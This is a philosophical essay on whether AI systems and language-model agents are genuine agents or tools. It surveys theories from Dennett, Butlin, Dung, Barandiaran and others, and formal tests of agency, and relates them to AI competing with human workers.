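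This does not make everything an agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, point out that Dennett requires the attribution to explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. Saying that a thermometer believes it is 20 degrees adds nothing to knowing how it works. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, similarly proposes testing whether there are good explanatory reasons to view an AI system as an intentional agent. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, describes attributing agency as a form of compression. Saying that a chess program "is trying to save its queen" replaces a description of millions of calculations, and people choose the shorter description when it predicts well enough.

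As a counterexample to tests based on behaviour, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up its replies in a gigantic table of every possible exchange. An observer could predict its replies by treating it as a thinker, although it does no thinking. Millière and Buckner argue that language models don't work like this, because they produce text absent from their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. But Block's example shows that successful prediction can't reveal how a system works inside.

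Whether a system has desires in any deeper sense may not matter to someone who has to compete with it. A trader who assumes that a rival's program wants to buy cheaply will prepare for its next offer either way. Dennett's criterion therefore suits the agency reply well, but it sets a low standard, which even a 1980s chess computer can meet.

### Learning from consequences

Fred Dretske thought that an agent's own history had to explain its behaviour. Suppose a bird pecks at a red pellet, finds it tasty and learns to eat red pellets. On Dretske's account, this is an action because three things are true:

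1. The bird has an internal state that occurs when a red pellet is in view.
2. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state goes with red pellets.

A thermostat also has an internal state that varies with a feature of its surroundings, and the state turns on the heating. But an engineer set up this connection, rather than the thermostat learning it. Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should matter more than evolution or design. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, replies that without the learning condition, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He admits that the condition needs a fuller defence.

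Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to satisfy. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories through supervised learning, in which a program receives an input, produces an output and then gets the correct answer. It acquired an internal state that correlated with pictures of pandas and learned to output "panda" when in that state. AlexNet therefore satisfies all three conditions, yet it does not seem to pursue any goals.

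What AlexNet lacks, Butlin argues, is any sensitivity to what its outputs lead to. Whether it labels a picture correctly or not, the next picture is the same. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an action changes the situation that the program faces next. Butlin's example is DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. For each situation *s* and action *a*, it keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of the error

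*R* + *γQ*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the new situation, *a′* is the best action available there, and *γ* is a number that reduces the weight of later rewards.

In a simple game, the player can pick up either a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or a key worth nothing. The key leads to a chest worth 10 points, which also ends the game. All estimates start at 0, *γ* is 0.9, and the program corrects half of each error. The first time it opens the chest, the error is 10 and the estimate for the chest rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for the key rises to 2.25. The coin's estimate can never exceed 1, so the program now ranks the key above the coin because the key leads to the chest, even though the key itself earns no points.

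Butlin treats sensitivity to instrumental value as the mark of an agent. An agent produces some of its outputs selectively because of a process that includes learning. This process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs to improve performance over a whole series of steps. A program remains an agent after engineers stop training it, because its learning history still explains what it does.

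Butlin accepts the odd implication of his account that a program might play exactly as well as DQN and still not be an agent. Engineers could record everything DQN does and use supervised learning to train a second program to copy it. Butlin says the copy would not be an agent, because its own training took no account of consequences. Dennett would have to treat the two programs alike, and so would anyone playing against them. This suggests that Butlin's criterion is better for explaining where goals come from than for identifying competitors.

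### Modelling what an action would do

DQN learns which actions are valuable without learning what they bring about. Other programs learn a model of their surroundings and use it to search ahead. R-Max, for instance, keeps one table of the situations that each action leads to and another of the rewards in each situation. It calculates the results of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and chooses the first action of the best sequence. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that programs that search ahead with a model can do something one may reasonably call acting for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of an action, given their goals, and act on those facts.

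Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), thinks this standard is too low. Parts of the human brain calculate the results of muscle movements in ways the person cannot think about, and few people would call the contents of these calculations the person's reasons. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and approve or reject them. He leaves open whether a system could have reasons in some less sophisticated way.

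*Agency as a functional kind* (Davoody Beni, 2026) proposes that the essential property of every agent is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. An agent in this sense can represent what would happen if it took an action that it may never take. The definition deliberately covers both living and artificial systems.

This proposal seems to divide machines differently from Butlin's. DQN qualifies as an agent under Butlin's criterion but has no model of outcomes. A warehouse robot whose programmers gave it a complete map can compare possible routes, but Butlin would exclude it because it learned nothing. Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, also compares possible routes, but taking one is the driver's action. The proposal can therefore exclude Google Maps only if "its actions" is read strictly as the system's own actions.

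The evidence that language models do this is mixed. Millière and Buckner describe a model trained only on records of Othello moves that developed an internal map of the board. When researchers altered a square on that map, the model's next move changed accordingly. But they found no evidence that it played out possible continuations to choose between them. Other studies they cite suggest that some language models do look ahead in text-based games. Chai and Railton think such models can support answers to "What if?" questions, though so far only in a rather shallow way.

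*Agency as a functional kind* assumes that agents share one underlying property. *Agency is not a natural kind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. It treats "agency" as a convenient summary of many facts about how a system makes decisions and acts on them. The summary works for humans, who resemble each other, but may mislead when people apply it to AI.

### What this means for language models

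Butlin argues that training a language model to predict text cannot make it an agent. The training text is fixed, so the model's predictions do not affect what comes next, and the model cannot learn to produce one word for the sake of a better one later. Its training therefore does not teach it to pursue a goal through a series of words, even though it may appear to do so when it generates whole pages.

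Reinforcement learning does favour words for that reason, because the grader scores a complete attempt, in which each token has affected every token after it. Butlin counts a simpler method, Monte Carlo control, as enough for agency. In this method, a program plays a game to the end many times, records the total reward that followed each action, and favours actions with a higher average. Training a language model on whole attempts is similar in the respect that matters to him, so models trained this way appear to satisfy his definition, at least on tasks like those they practised. In a later article, summarised by Millière and Buckner, Butlin argues that a language-model agent can meet the standard. On their reading, many arguably do, especially those trained on human preferences or given added software for memory and reflection.

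He also allows that a system becomes an agent gradually, as this kind of learning explains more of its behaviour. A language model may have learned its grammar through prediction and its habit of running tests before it stops through reinforcement. Barak's estimate of the share of computing power used for each can't show how much of the behaviour each produced, because a little training can change what a model does with abilities it already has.

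Sceptics often say that a language model only predicts the next token. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because it treats the task a system was trained on as a full description of what the system does. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people do many things besides reproduce. Training by prediction therefore doesn't rule out goals, though this argument gives no reason to think that any particular model has them.

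### Beliefs and desires in Smallville

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some language-model agents have beliefs and desires, which would meet even the standard theory's requirement that agents act for reasons. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a written biography with an occupation, relationships and goals. The software records the agent's observations as English sentences and uses a language model to rate each one's importance. The model then draws general conclusions from these records and writes a plan for the next day, which it can revise as things happen.

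One agent's biography included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and changed the plans to suit them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that the agent believes something if its memory contains a sentence expressing it, and desires something if its memory contains a sentence expressing a desire for it. They then check the proposal against the main theories of belief and desire.

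One theory holds that desiring a party means being disposed to act in ways that would bring one about if one's beliefs were true, and the agent has this disposition. Dennett's theory requires the desire to make sense of the agent's behaviour, and little else would connect a day of such conversations. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor require internal states that have meanings, cause behaviour and mostly obey common-sense generalisations about belief and desire. The sentences in the agent's memory have meanings and change what it does. Philosophers have long debated whether humans think in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini joke that these agents certainly think in one, namely English.

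They acknowledge that theories which tie desire to pleasure or belief to conscious experience may give a different answer. Millière and Buckner report that a language model's answers can change with the wording of the question, which makes it doubtful that the model has stable beliefs. They also describe attempts to find an internal record of which statements are true in language models. One detector that worked on plain statements did worse than chance on the same statements with a "not" added. These findings weaken the case for beliefs in the model itself more than the case for beliefs in the Smallville agents, whose supposed beliefs are sentences in a file that anyone can read.

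Butlin accepts that such systems can be agents but doubts that they have desires. As Millière and Buckner explain, he thinks that desires must form a coherent set that the system acquires through learning, and most language-model agents get their goals from designers. (Some philosophers go further and say that an agent's goals must be its own.)

Shea, in *Representation and Agency* (2026), gives coherence a larger role. A person at a buffet wants both food and the respect of friends, and has to weigh them fairly consistently. An agent that pays for a courier in the morning because speed matters, then cancels the courier in the afternoon because money matters, has a sensible reason each time but achieves nothing. Shea points out that Dennett's approach automatically requires some coherence, because nobody can predict a system from its goals if it keeps undermining them. Someone who finds goals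 inside a system, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do, still has to show that those goals work together.

### Dung's five dimensions

Dung keeps most of these criteria and treats agency as a profile on five dimensions, each of which comes in degrees.

- **Goal-directedness.** At a minimum, a system seeks certain states in many situations and restores them after a disturbance. At a high level, it calculates the value of the outcomes that its possible actions would have.
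- **Autonomy.** A minimally autonomous system can start to act without someone activating it. A highly autonomous one also relies on what it has learned more than on what its designer built in.
- **Efficacy.** A system has none if a person must carry out its suggestions, a little if it acts under supervision or in a virtual world, and a lot if it changes the physical world without help.
- **Planning.** The system has learned to value steps for what they make possible, and scores higher the further ahead it can plan.
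- **Acting for reasons.** The system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons.

Dung himself discusses chess programs and ChatGPT. The table applies his definitions to other systems and uses "medium" for anything between his minimal and high levels.

| | Thermostat | Chess engine | Chatbot | Language-model agent | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: restores the set temperature after a draught | High: compares the positions its moves could lead to | Minimal: tends towards answers like those that earned reward | Medium: tries another repair when a test fails | High: compares outcomes and changes course |
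| Autonomy | Minimal: switches on unprompted but follows a fixed rule | None: waits for a position to analyse | None: waits for a prompt | Low: needs an instruction, then continues alone | High: starts work unasked and learns new aims |
| Efficacy | High but narrow: heats the room without help | Low: moves pieces on a virtual board | None: a person carries out its advice | Low: edits files itself under supervision | High: acts directly on the world |
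| Planning | None: responds only to the current temperature | High if it learned to judge positions, none if programmers wrote all the rules | Minimal: learned to produce whole answers, but rarely plans beyond the conversation | Medium: reproduces a fault before trying to fix it | High: plans over months or years |
| Acting for reasons | None: has no beliefs | None: cannot reflect on why it prefers a move | Disputed: the reasons it outputs may not cause its answers | Disputed: written goals direct it, but its ability to reflect is uncertain | High: can question and reject a reason |

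Dung says that *A* is more of an agent than *B* only if *A* scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By that rule, a language-model agent is more of an agent than a chatbot, provided it is no worse at acting for reasons, and a human employee is more of an agent than either. A thermostat and a chatbot cannot be ranked, because the thermostat scores higher on autonomy and efficacy but the chatbot scores higher on planning.

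A thermostat has more efficacy than a chatbot, in Dung's sense, because efficacy measures how independently a system acts but not its range of actions. *Agency from a causal perspective* separates the options a system has from the influence of its choices. A thermostat can only choose how much heat to produce, while most people can choose among a great many physical and verbal actions. A language model has far more influence if millions of people use it than if only its developers do. Dung would give the chatbot no efficacy in either case, since people still have to act on what it tells them.

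Chai and Railton's list of seven capacities overlaps with Dung's but leaves out efficacy and adds learning from the difference between what a system expected and what happened. Most language-model agents do poorly on this added criterion because their parameters stay fixed, so they will repeat an error unless the software saves a record of it. An employer would notice that a trainee learns from mistakes without such a record.

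The table also clarifies Margaryan's claim that machines lack forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity. A language-model agent that reproduces a fault before fixing it shows at least a modest form of forethought, and one that undoes a failed change corrects its own behavior. Her case is strongest for self-reflexivity, the ability to examine one's own thinking and motives. This ability is close to what Dung requires for acting for reasons. It is also the hardest of the four to test, because a model can produce fluent criticism of its own reasoning whether or not it has examined that reasoning.

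### Whether a graded account avoids the question

Dung scores systems on five dimensions of agency, and a system that falls below the minimum on all five is not an agent. He argues that four of the dimensions require some degree of the fifth, goal-directedness, so in practice a system is not an agent if it has no goals even in the minimal sense. A table and a pocket calculator are therefore not agents. A chess engine is, and so is a large language model, to which Dung attributes the goal of predicting text accurately.

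This rule gives a definite answer, but it also counts bacteria as agents, so meeting it doesn't show that a system could compete with people for jobs. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) proposes a stricter threshold, defining agents as systems whose actions and goals are always influenced by their accessible history, their adaptive repertoire and their environment. A language-model agent's actions depend on the record of what it has done so far, but its main goal usually stays as the user wrote it, so it may well fail the part of the definition about goals.

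Any such threshold has to be justified by a purpose, and different purposes favour different thresholds. Dung suggests that the ability to endorse one's own interests might matter for whether a system deserves moral consideration, while efficacy and long-term planning matter for whether it could seize power. For competition at work, the important dimensions are those that correspond to things the user does. In the online shop example, the programmer made up for the chatbot's lack of efficacy and planning. The language-model agent took over that work without anyone settling whether it acts for reasons.

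The scores measure how much a system does by itself, but not how well. A language-model agent that plans twenty steps and breaks the shop's checkout has the same profile as one that repairs it. In terms of the values compared earlier, a higher score means that *A* covers more of the job, because the system completes more of it alone. *A* can still be small, and the score doesn't show whether a programmer who checks the work would still make *HA* larger.

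## Whether assigned goals make a system a tool

Dung's dimensions mostly describe how a system pursues its goals, but another objection to calling AI systems agents concerns where those goals come from. The programmer wanted the shop's discount codes to work, while the language-model agent that repaired them had nothing to gain or lose. Some philosophers conclude that a system is not an agent if people gave it all its goals, and others call it an agent only in a minimal sense. A defender of the tool-user claim can go further and say that such a system must be a tool.

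### Goals that come from staying in existence

The most demanding version of the objection comes from research on very simple living things. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) compares definitions of "agent" from robotics, AI and biology. One allows an agent to pursue "internal or external goals", while another requires it to pursue "its own agenda". All the definitions describe a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. The paper then works out what each part of that description requires.

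An agent must have individuality, which means that it draws the boundary between itself and its surroundings, as a cell does when it makes its membrane. A table, a lamp and a computer form a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A robot's parts are more closely integrated, but an observer or designer still decides what counts as the robot working properly. Agents can't all depend on observers to draw their boundaries, because each observer would then need another observer, and so on without end.

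**Interactional asymmetry** requires an agent to be a source of activity and not just undergo what happens to it. The agent doesn't have to supply most of the energy. A gliding bird, for example, takes most of its energy from the wind and steers with slight movements of its wings. But the activity must come from the system as a whole, so a tremor caused by Parkinson's disease is not an action, although it starts inside the body.

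Normativity requires an agent to regulate its activity by norms, which arise from what it needs to keep existing. Sugar is good for a bacterium because it sustains the bacterium's chemistry, and poison is bad because it destroys that chemistry. When the bacterium swims towards sugar, it is following a norm that nobody assigned to it.

Tomczyk points out in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that none of these conditions refers to being alive. She argues that they can support a claim to agency for groups and human-machine systems. A machine could in principle meet them too, if it had to act to keep itself going.

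The norms also need not concern physical survival. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) argues that a person's habits form a network that sustains itself through what the person does. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher works hard to get a paragraph right because doing so is part of remaining a philosopher. Without this extension, the theory could hardly explain why someone would go on a hunger strike.

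### The verdict on language models

Barandiaran and Almendros apply the three conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems. They acknowledge that a language model easily counts as an agent for philosophers who define the mind by its ability to represent the world and draw inferences. They think this standard is too generous because it doesn't distinguish an action from any other output.

They conclude that language models fail the test of individuality. People build and maintain the model, and its outputs don't help keep it in existence. It is also unclear whether the system is the text the model is processing, the network of parameters, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs.

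Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models also fail on normativity, because nothing is at stake for them and developers choose the measure of error that training reduces. They observe that a model can often find mistakes in its own work when asked, but otherwise continues without detecting them. This evidence is weaker for a language-model agent, which may run a test, detect a failure and try again without being asked. They could answer that people chose the test or trained the model to run it. Their point about stakes is harder to answer, since an agent that leaves a shop's checkout broken loses nothing.

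They conclude that language models partly satisfy asymmetry, but not enough to be agents. A model starts only when prompted, and they compare what follows to rolling downhill along a path that its parameters and chance determine. But each token it produces becomes part of its next input, so the system partly reshapes the slope as it rolls. Software for memory, planning and using tools strengthens this effect.

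"Transforming Agency: On the Mode of Existence of Large Language Models" calls ChatGPT an automaton rather than an agent, and describes it as "a library-that-talks". In the paper's terms, an agent performs actions, whose purpose it defines itself, while an automaton performs operations, whose purpose someone else defines. A "task" can be either. Checking an invoice is an action when a bookkeeper does it and an operation when a program does it, but the employer pays for the same task in both cases.

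This is compatible with much of the agency reply. Barandiaran and Almendros write that if an autonomous agent is just an automatic system that does a series of tasks efficiently, language models with the right additions "might already deserve the name". They leave open whether any system can complete long tasks efficiently without agency in their stricter sense. If one can, a machine could fail all three conditions and still take the bookkeeper's job.

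### Goals that belong to the designers

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa reaches a milder conclusion from the same 2009 paper. She adopts that paper's general description of an agent but does not require the norms to come from the system's own persistence. She therefore accepts that some AI systems have minimal agency, though she argues that their goals belong to the people who designed them.

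Her example is an app that monitors a user's mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed in advance, and when the signs are unclear it may overestimate the risk of self-harm. The software's workings can't fully explain this caution, which makes sense because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. The app may also set its own goals, such as finding out how the user slept, but these sub-goals serve the designers' aims.

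Popa says the same of artificial organisms. If scientists made some that could reproduce, the offspring would exist because reproduction took fewer resources than building each generation from scratch. But suppose a laboratory assembles a bacterium to clean up spilled oil, identical to a wild one that feeds on oil. The 2009 definition concerns how a system is organised now, so if the wild bacterium is an agent, the copy must be one too. The copy exists because of the laboratory's purpose, but oil is good for it because of its own chemistry. Designers and users also give a language-model agent a purpose, but on Barandiaran and Almendros's account, nothing is good or bad for it.

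In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current systems have even basic agency. They argue that a bacterium continually adapts to its environment to survive, while an AI system cannot adapt its behaviour to new situations and optimises outcomes that people specified in advance. Their point about adaptation is more accurate for a chatbot that answers a single question than for a language-model agent, which changes its approach as its record of failed attempts grows.

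On their account, full autonomy requires much more. An autonomous agent sets and ranks its own goals, has a reasonable range of worthwhile options, and can examine and revise its values. They illustrate the need for options with the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit, who is hardly directing his own life because he can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later.

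Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because others imposed values on both. This comparison supports their conclusion about autonomy but undermines the one about agency. A woman whose family taught her never to question her husband may not be fully autonomous, yet she is plainly an agent, and she could do most jobs as well as anyone. The stronger part of their argument is that she might one day question what she learned, whereas they think current AI systems cannot.

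### Borrowed meaning

A more radical objection is that a language model's goals mean nothing to it. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, bases this on intentionality, the philosophical term for being about something. When a person sees a dog in a yard and thinks "there is a dog in the yard", the thought is about the dog and means something to the person. Keshet calls this intrinsic intentionality. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A thermometer with the wrong reading is faulty, but it isn't mistaken in the way the person would be if there were no dog.

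Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and be able to regard its actions as its own. A language model may state in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking one in the next, without having to reconcile the two. Keshet concludes that language models are not morally responsible for anything, and that responsibility remains with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them.

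The title refers to how software selects each token at random, using the probabilities the model computes. Keshet argues correctly that this randomness makes the output vary but does not make the model its author. However, the case for agency doesn't depend on randomness. If the software always selected the most probable token, a language-model agent could still search the shop's code, run tests and undo failed changes. Butlin's criterion would also give the same result with or without random selection, because it depends on how the system learned.

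Keshet also says that sampling plays no part in training. That is correct for training on fixed text, but reinforcement learning trains a model on attempts it produced by sampling. His claim about meaning could still be true, because rewarding a model for successful repairs does not obviously make a repair mean anything to it.

### Whether there is anyone for the goal to belong to

A system can adopt a goal only if there is something in it to do the adopting. The same language model can write as a patient teacher in one conversation and a ruthless negotiator in another. If these are characters, it is unclear whether the negotiator's desire for a low price belongs to the model, to the character or to nobody. An actor who plays Macbeth does not want to be king of Scotland, but does have other wants after the performance. Sceptics doubt that a language model has any wants beyond those of its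 characters.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, develop a related worry about identity. They argue that before anyone can attribute plans or goals to an agent, four things must be true:

- **Identifiability:** an observer can tell the agent apart from its environment and from other agents.
- **Continuity:** it remains the same agent while it is running.
- **Persistence:** it is recognisably the same agent when someone runs it again.
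- **Consistency:** its descriptions and actions do not contradict each other.

Language models cause difficulties for all four. They keep no record of earlier exchanges unless the software supplies one. Their answers can differ when the same prompt is repeated or slightly reworded. Several agents can run on one model at once. Supplying a record makes the system more coherent, but shortening or editing that record may change the agent's apparent commitments. Perrier and Bennett do not oppose using such systems, but they want developers to measure how stable an agent's identity is before, during and after deployment.

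Companies have no bodies and get their identity from stable institutions such as the law. A language-model agent might get a similar identity from its account, files and permissions, though it needs very little of this for a short task. When a programmer asks an agent to repair a checkout, the instruction stays in the text that the model processes, and each step can depend on it. If a model playing a ruthless negotiator talks a seller into a lower price, the seller loses real money even though the negotiator is a character.

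The identity objection is therefore strongest against claims about what an AI system wants over many months or across all its conversations. It also matters in practice. If a company runs an agent on 100 invoices of the same kind and the agent treats 10 of them differently for no good reason, somebody has to find those 10, and that work lowers *A*, the value of what the system produces alone.

### Living instruments

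People don't consider an accountant a tool just because her employer decides which accounts she prepares. A soldier may capture a bridge only because an officer ordered it. Breeders gave sheepdogs their urge to herd, and shepherds train them to do it on command, but the dogs still round up the sheep themselves. A company pursues the purpose its founders chose. Humans did not choose their basic drives either, since hunger, fear and attachment to children come from evolution.

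A sceptic can reply that these cases differ from AI. The accountant, the soldier and the dog have needs and interests apart from their work, and a company contains people who do. Evolution, for its part, has no intentions. Popa argues that living things only look designed for a purpose, while AI systems have designers with purposes.

The reply is fair, but it changes the argument. The original claim was that a system is a tool because somebody assigned its goal, and the new one is that somebody assigned every goal the system has. The new claim may well be true of language-model agents, but it would show only that they have no goals of their own. They might still be agents, depending on which theory of agency is right, and they could still replace an accountant if they prepared accounts well enough.

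A thing can also be both a tool and an agent, because it can pursue a goal while someone uses it for their own purpose. Aristotle recognised this in the *Politics*, where he divided instruments into lifeless and living ones. For a ship's pilot, he wrote, the rudder is a lifeless instrument and the lookout a living one. The lookout watches the sea and decides what is dangerous, and the pilot uses his warnings to steer.

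Aristotle defended slavery by claiming that some people were slaves by nature because they could not deliberate. His defence was false and cruel. Using someone as an instrument does not stop them from being an agent. Enslaved people were agents whom others used as instruments, and that is much of what was wrong with slavery.

Aristotle imagined shuttles that could weave by themselves and said that master craftsmen would then need no assistants. Such a shuttle would still be the craftsman's tool, but it would also compete with the assistants for work. It can be both a tool and a competitor because the two words describe its relations to different people. In the same way, software that answers an insurance company's calls can be the owner's tool and still compete with the staff.

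### Refusing and resigning

An accountant can also refuse to falsify the accounts, or resign. Barandiaran and Almendros consider this ability very important. They say a system able to create its own norms could also accept commands and adopt other people's norms, but it would be "open to revolt". They consider such agents the most powerful and most dangerous assistants, and suggest that language models' lack of this ability may be an intended safety feature.

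Agency can't require the freedom to resign, since conscripts and enslaved people are agents without it. The ability to refuse for a reason matters more. Even a trained animal can have something like this ability. Guide dogs, for example, learn to disobey a command that would lead their owner into traffic.

A chatbot that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent also seems to refuse, but it does so because its developers trained it to. It follows their instructions over the user's, much as a cashier follows the law in refusing to sell alcohol to a child. At the other extreme, a printer that fails to print because of a paper jam is malfunctioning, not refusing.

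Suppose someone tells a language-model agent to delete a shop's old customer records, and it stops because there is no backup. Three checks would help show whether this is more than a malfunction or a trained response. Researchers could reword the instruction and see whether the agent still stops. They could make a backup and see whether it goes ahead, which would suggest the risk of losing data was its reason. And they could search its instructions and training for anything that rewarded it for stopping in such cases. If it passed all three, its refusal would resemble the accountant's much more closely.

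Resignation would be harder to recognise, because people usually resign in order to do something else. A developer could give an agent a command that ends any task, but using it would be weak evidence of resignation unless the agent did so in a pattern that made sense, such as ending every task that involved deceiving customers. When a system exceeds its instructions, that is not clear evidence of rebellion either, because it may be pursuing an assigned goal too zealously.

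A sceptic could trace any such refusal to the training text, just as one could trace the accountant's honesty to its source, perhaps her parents or her professional training. Formosa and colleagues propose that an agent must be able to examine and revise its values. This requirement avoids the problem because it does not depend on where the values came from.

An AI system's inability to refuse work or resign counts against its being an agent, but may make it more attractive to employers as a replacement for human workers. Software that replaces call-centre staff, for example, cannot strike for better pay. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that systems like ChatGPT remove people, along with their "capacity for disobedience, resistance, and uprising", from the sources of power.

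### Competition, responsibility and moral status

Several of these disputes don't directly affect competition. Whether a model's words mean anything to it matters for whether anyone can blame it, but a translator who loses work to the model is no better off if the words mean nothing to it. Formosa and colleagues give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The campers lose their food even though nobody blames the bear, which is an agent but not a moral agent.

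Consciousness matters for moral patiency, or being something that others can wrong. Formosa and colleagues argue that responsibility may not require moral patiency, because a future system without consciousness might have a limited form of moral agency even though nobody could wrong it. Whether a system maintains its own existence could also matter for its moral status, but this is irrelevant to an employer who wants someone to check invoices.

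The origin of a system's goals matters mainly for responsibility. Popa discusses a toy robot that learns to run around a flat and injures a child. If people consider only what the robot learned, nobody seems responsible. She argues that its designers wanted it to entertain children and should have made sure it did so safely. Gervais and Nay (2026) similarly argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without granting it personhood, consciousness or moral standing.

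Disputes about whether a system chooses good sub-goals or behaves consistently across runs are relevant to competition with humans, because they concern how much of the job still needs a person.

Responsibility can also affect competition indirectly, through law and trust. If only a person can be held responsible for a collapsed bridge, the law may require an engineer to approve the design even when software does all the calculations better. The engineer then keeps a role for reasons that have little to do with skill at designing bridges, though one engineer may be enough where ten used to work.

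## Formal tests that separate agents from other systems

Philosophers who agree that agents pursue goals can still disagree about whether a particular machine pursues them. Some computer scientists have therefore tried to define agency precisely enough that two observers can run the same test and compare results. One test measures whether a goal predicts a system's behaviour better than a fixed rule does. Another changes the effects of the system's actions and checks whether its behaviour changes in response.

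### Predicting behaviour from a goal

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and outputs, then tries two kinds of description. One treats the system as a device that follows a rule linking inputs to outputs, and the other treats it as an agent that has a goal and tends to choose the best action for reaching it.

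The observer doesn't know which rule or goal is the right one, so the calculation averages over many of each. In the most general version, simpler descriptions count for more, and each extra bit of length halves a description's weight. The result is two numbers. *M*<sub>d</sub> is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is a device, and *M*<sub>g</sub> is its probability if the system is an agent. If the observer starts out thinking that both are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

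*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>g</sub> + *M*<sub>d</sub>).

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a robot passes five junctions and takes the shorter way to its charging station each time. Each turn has a probability of 0.9 under the agent description and 0.5 under the device description. Then *M*<sub>g</sub> is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and *M*<sub>d</sub> is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, so the probability that the robot is an agent is about 0.95. An observer who initially thought that only one robot in ten was an agent would put the probability at 0.68 after the same five turns.

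Orseau and his co-authors borrow three examples from Dennett. Someone who says that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which physics predicts directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "switch on below 20 degrees" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The part of AlphaGo that proposes moves is much easier to describe as an agent that wants to win at Go, even though it only reacts to the board and never searches ahead.

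One test of the calculation used a triangle that moved around a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions could use only the triangle's last move and what was in front of it, while the agent descriptions gave it one of the balloons as a goal. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was over 900 times more probable under the agent descriptions. When it ran in circles, its path was much more probable under the device descriptions. The triangle once took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away and was still classified as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach at all.

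On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The test classified it as an agent if the agent descriptions allowed for a change of goal and as a device if they did not, although its moves were the same in both cases. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on such assumptions and call it a subjective probability, which reflects what the observer already knows and assumes.

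A more serious weakness is that the calculation uses only what the system actually did. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves exactly as if its goal were to stop the water. A model can also predict well overall but miss the behaviour that matters most. According to *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), a model that assumes only that people tend to repeat their last choice can predict choices reasonably well in a task where the better option changes, even though it cannot represent why anyone would switch.

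### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change how they choose actions if those actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that learned its customers had become more sensitive to price would set a different price. This definition excludes the rock, because it would stay the same size in a wider pipe.

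The formal version uses a causal graph, a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares. Its choice to go left or right (*D*) affects where it ends up (*X*), which affects whether it gets some cheese (*U*), so the graph is *D* → *X* → *U*. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

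Each variable also has a **mechanism variable**, which determines how it depends on its causes. The mechanism variable for the mouse's position is *p*, the one for the cheese is *q*, and the one for the mouse's choice is its decision rule. Experimenters can change a mechanism and see whether any other mechanism changes as a result. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

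Its best choice therefore depends on both the ice and the cheese:

| Chance of going where it intended (*p*) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (*q*) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

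A mouse that changes its decision rule in this way passes the test. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would do equally well in the first row but fail in the second.

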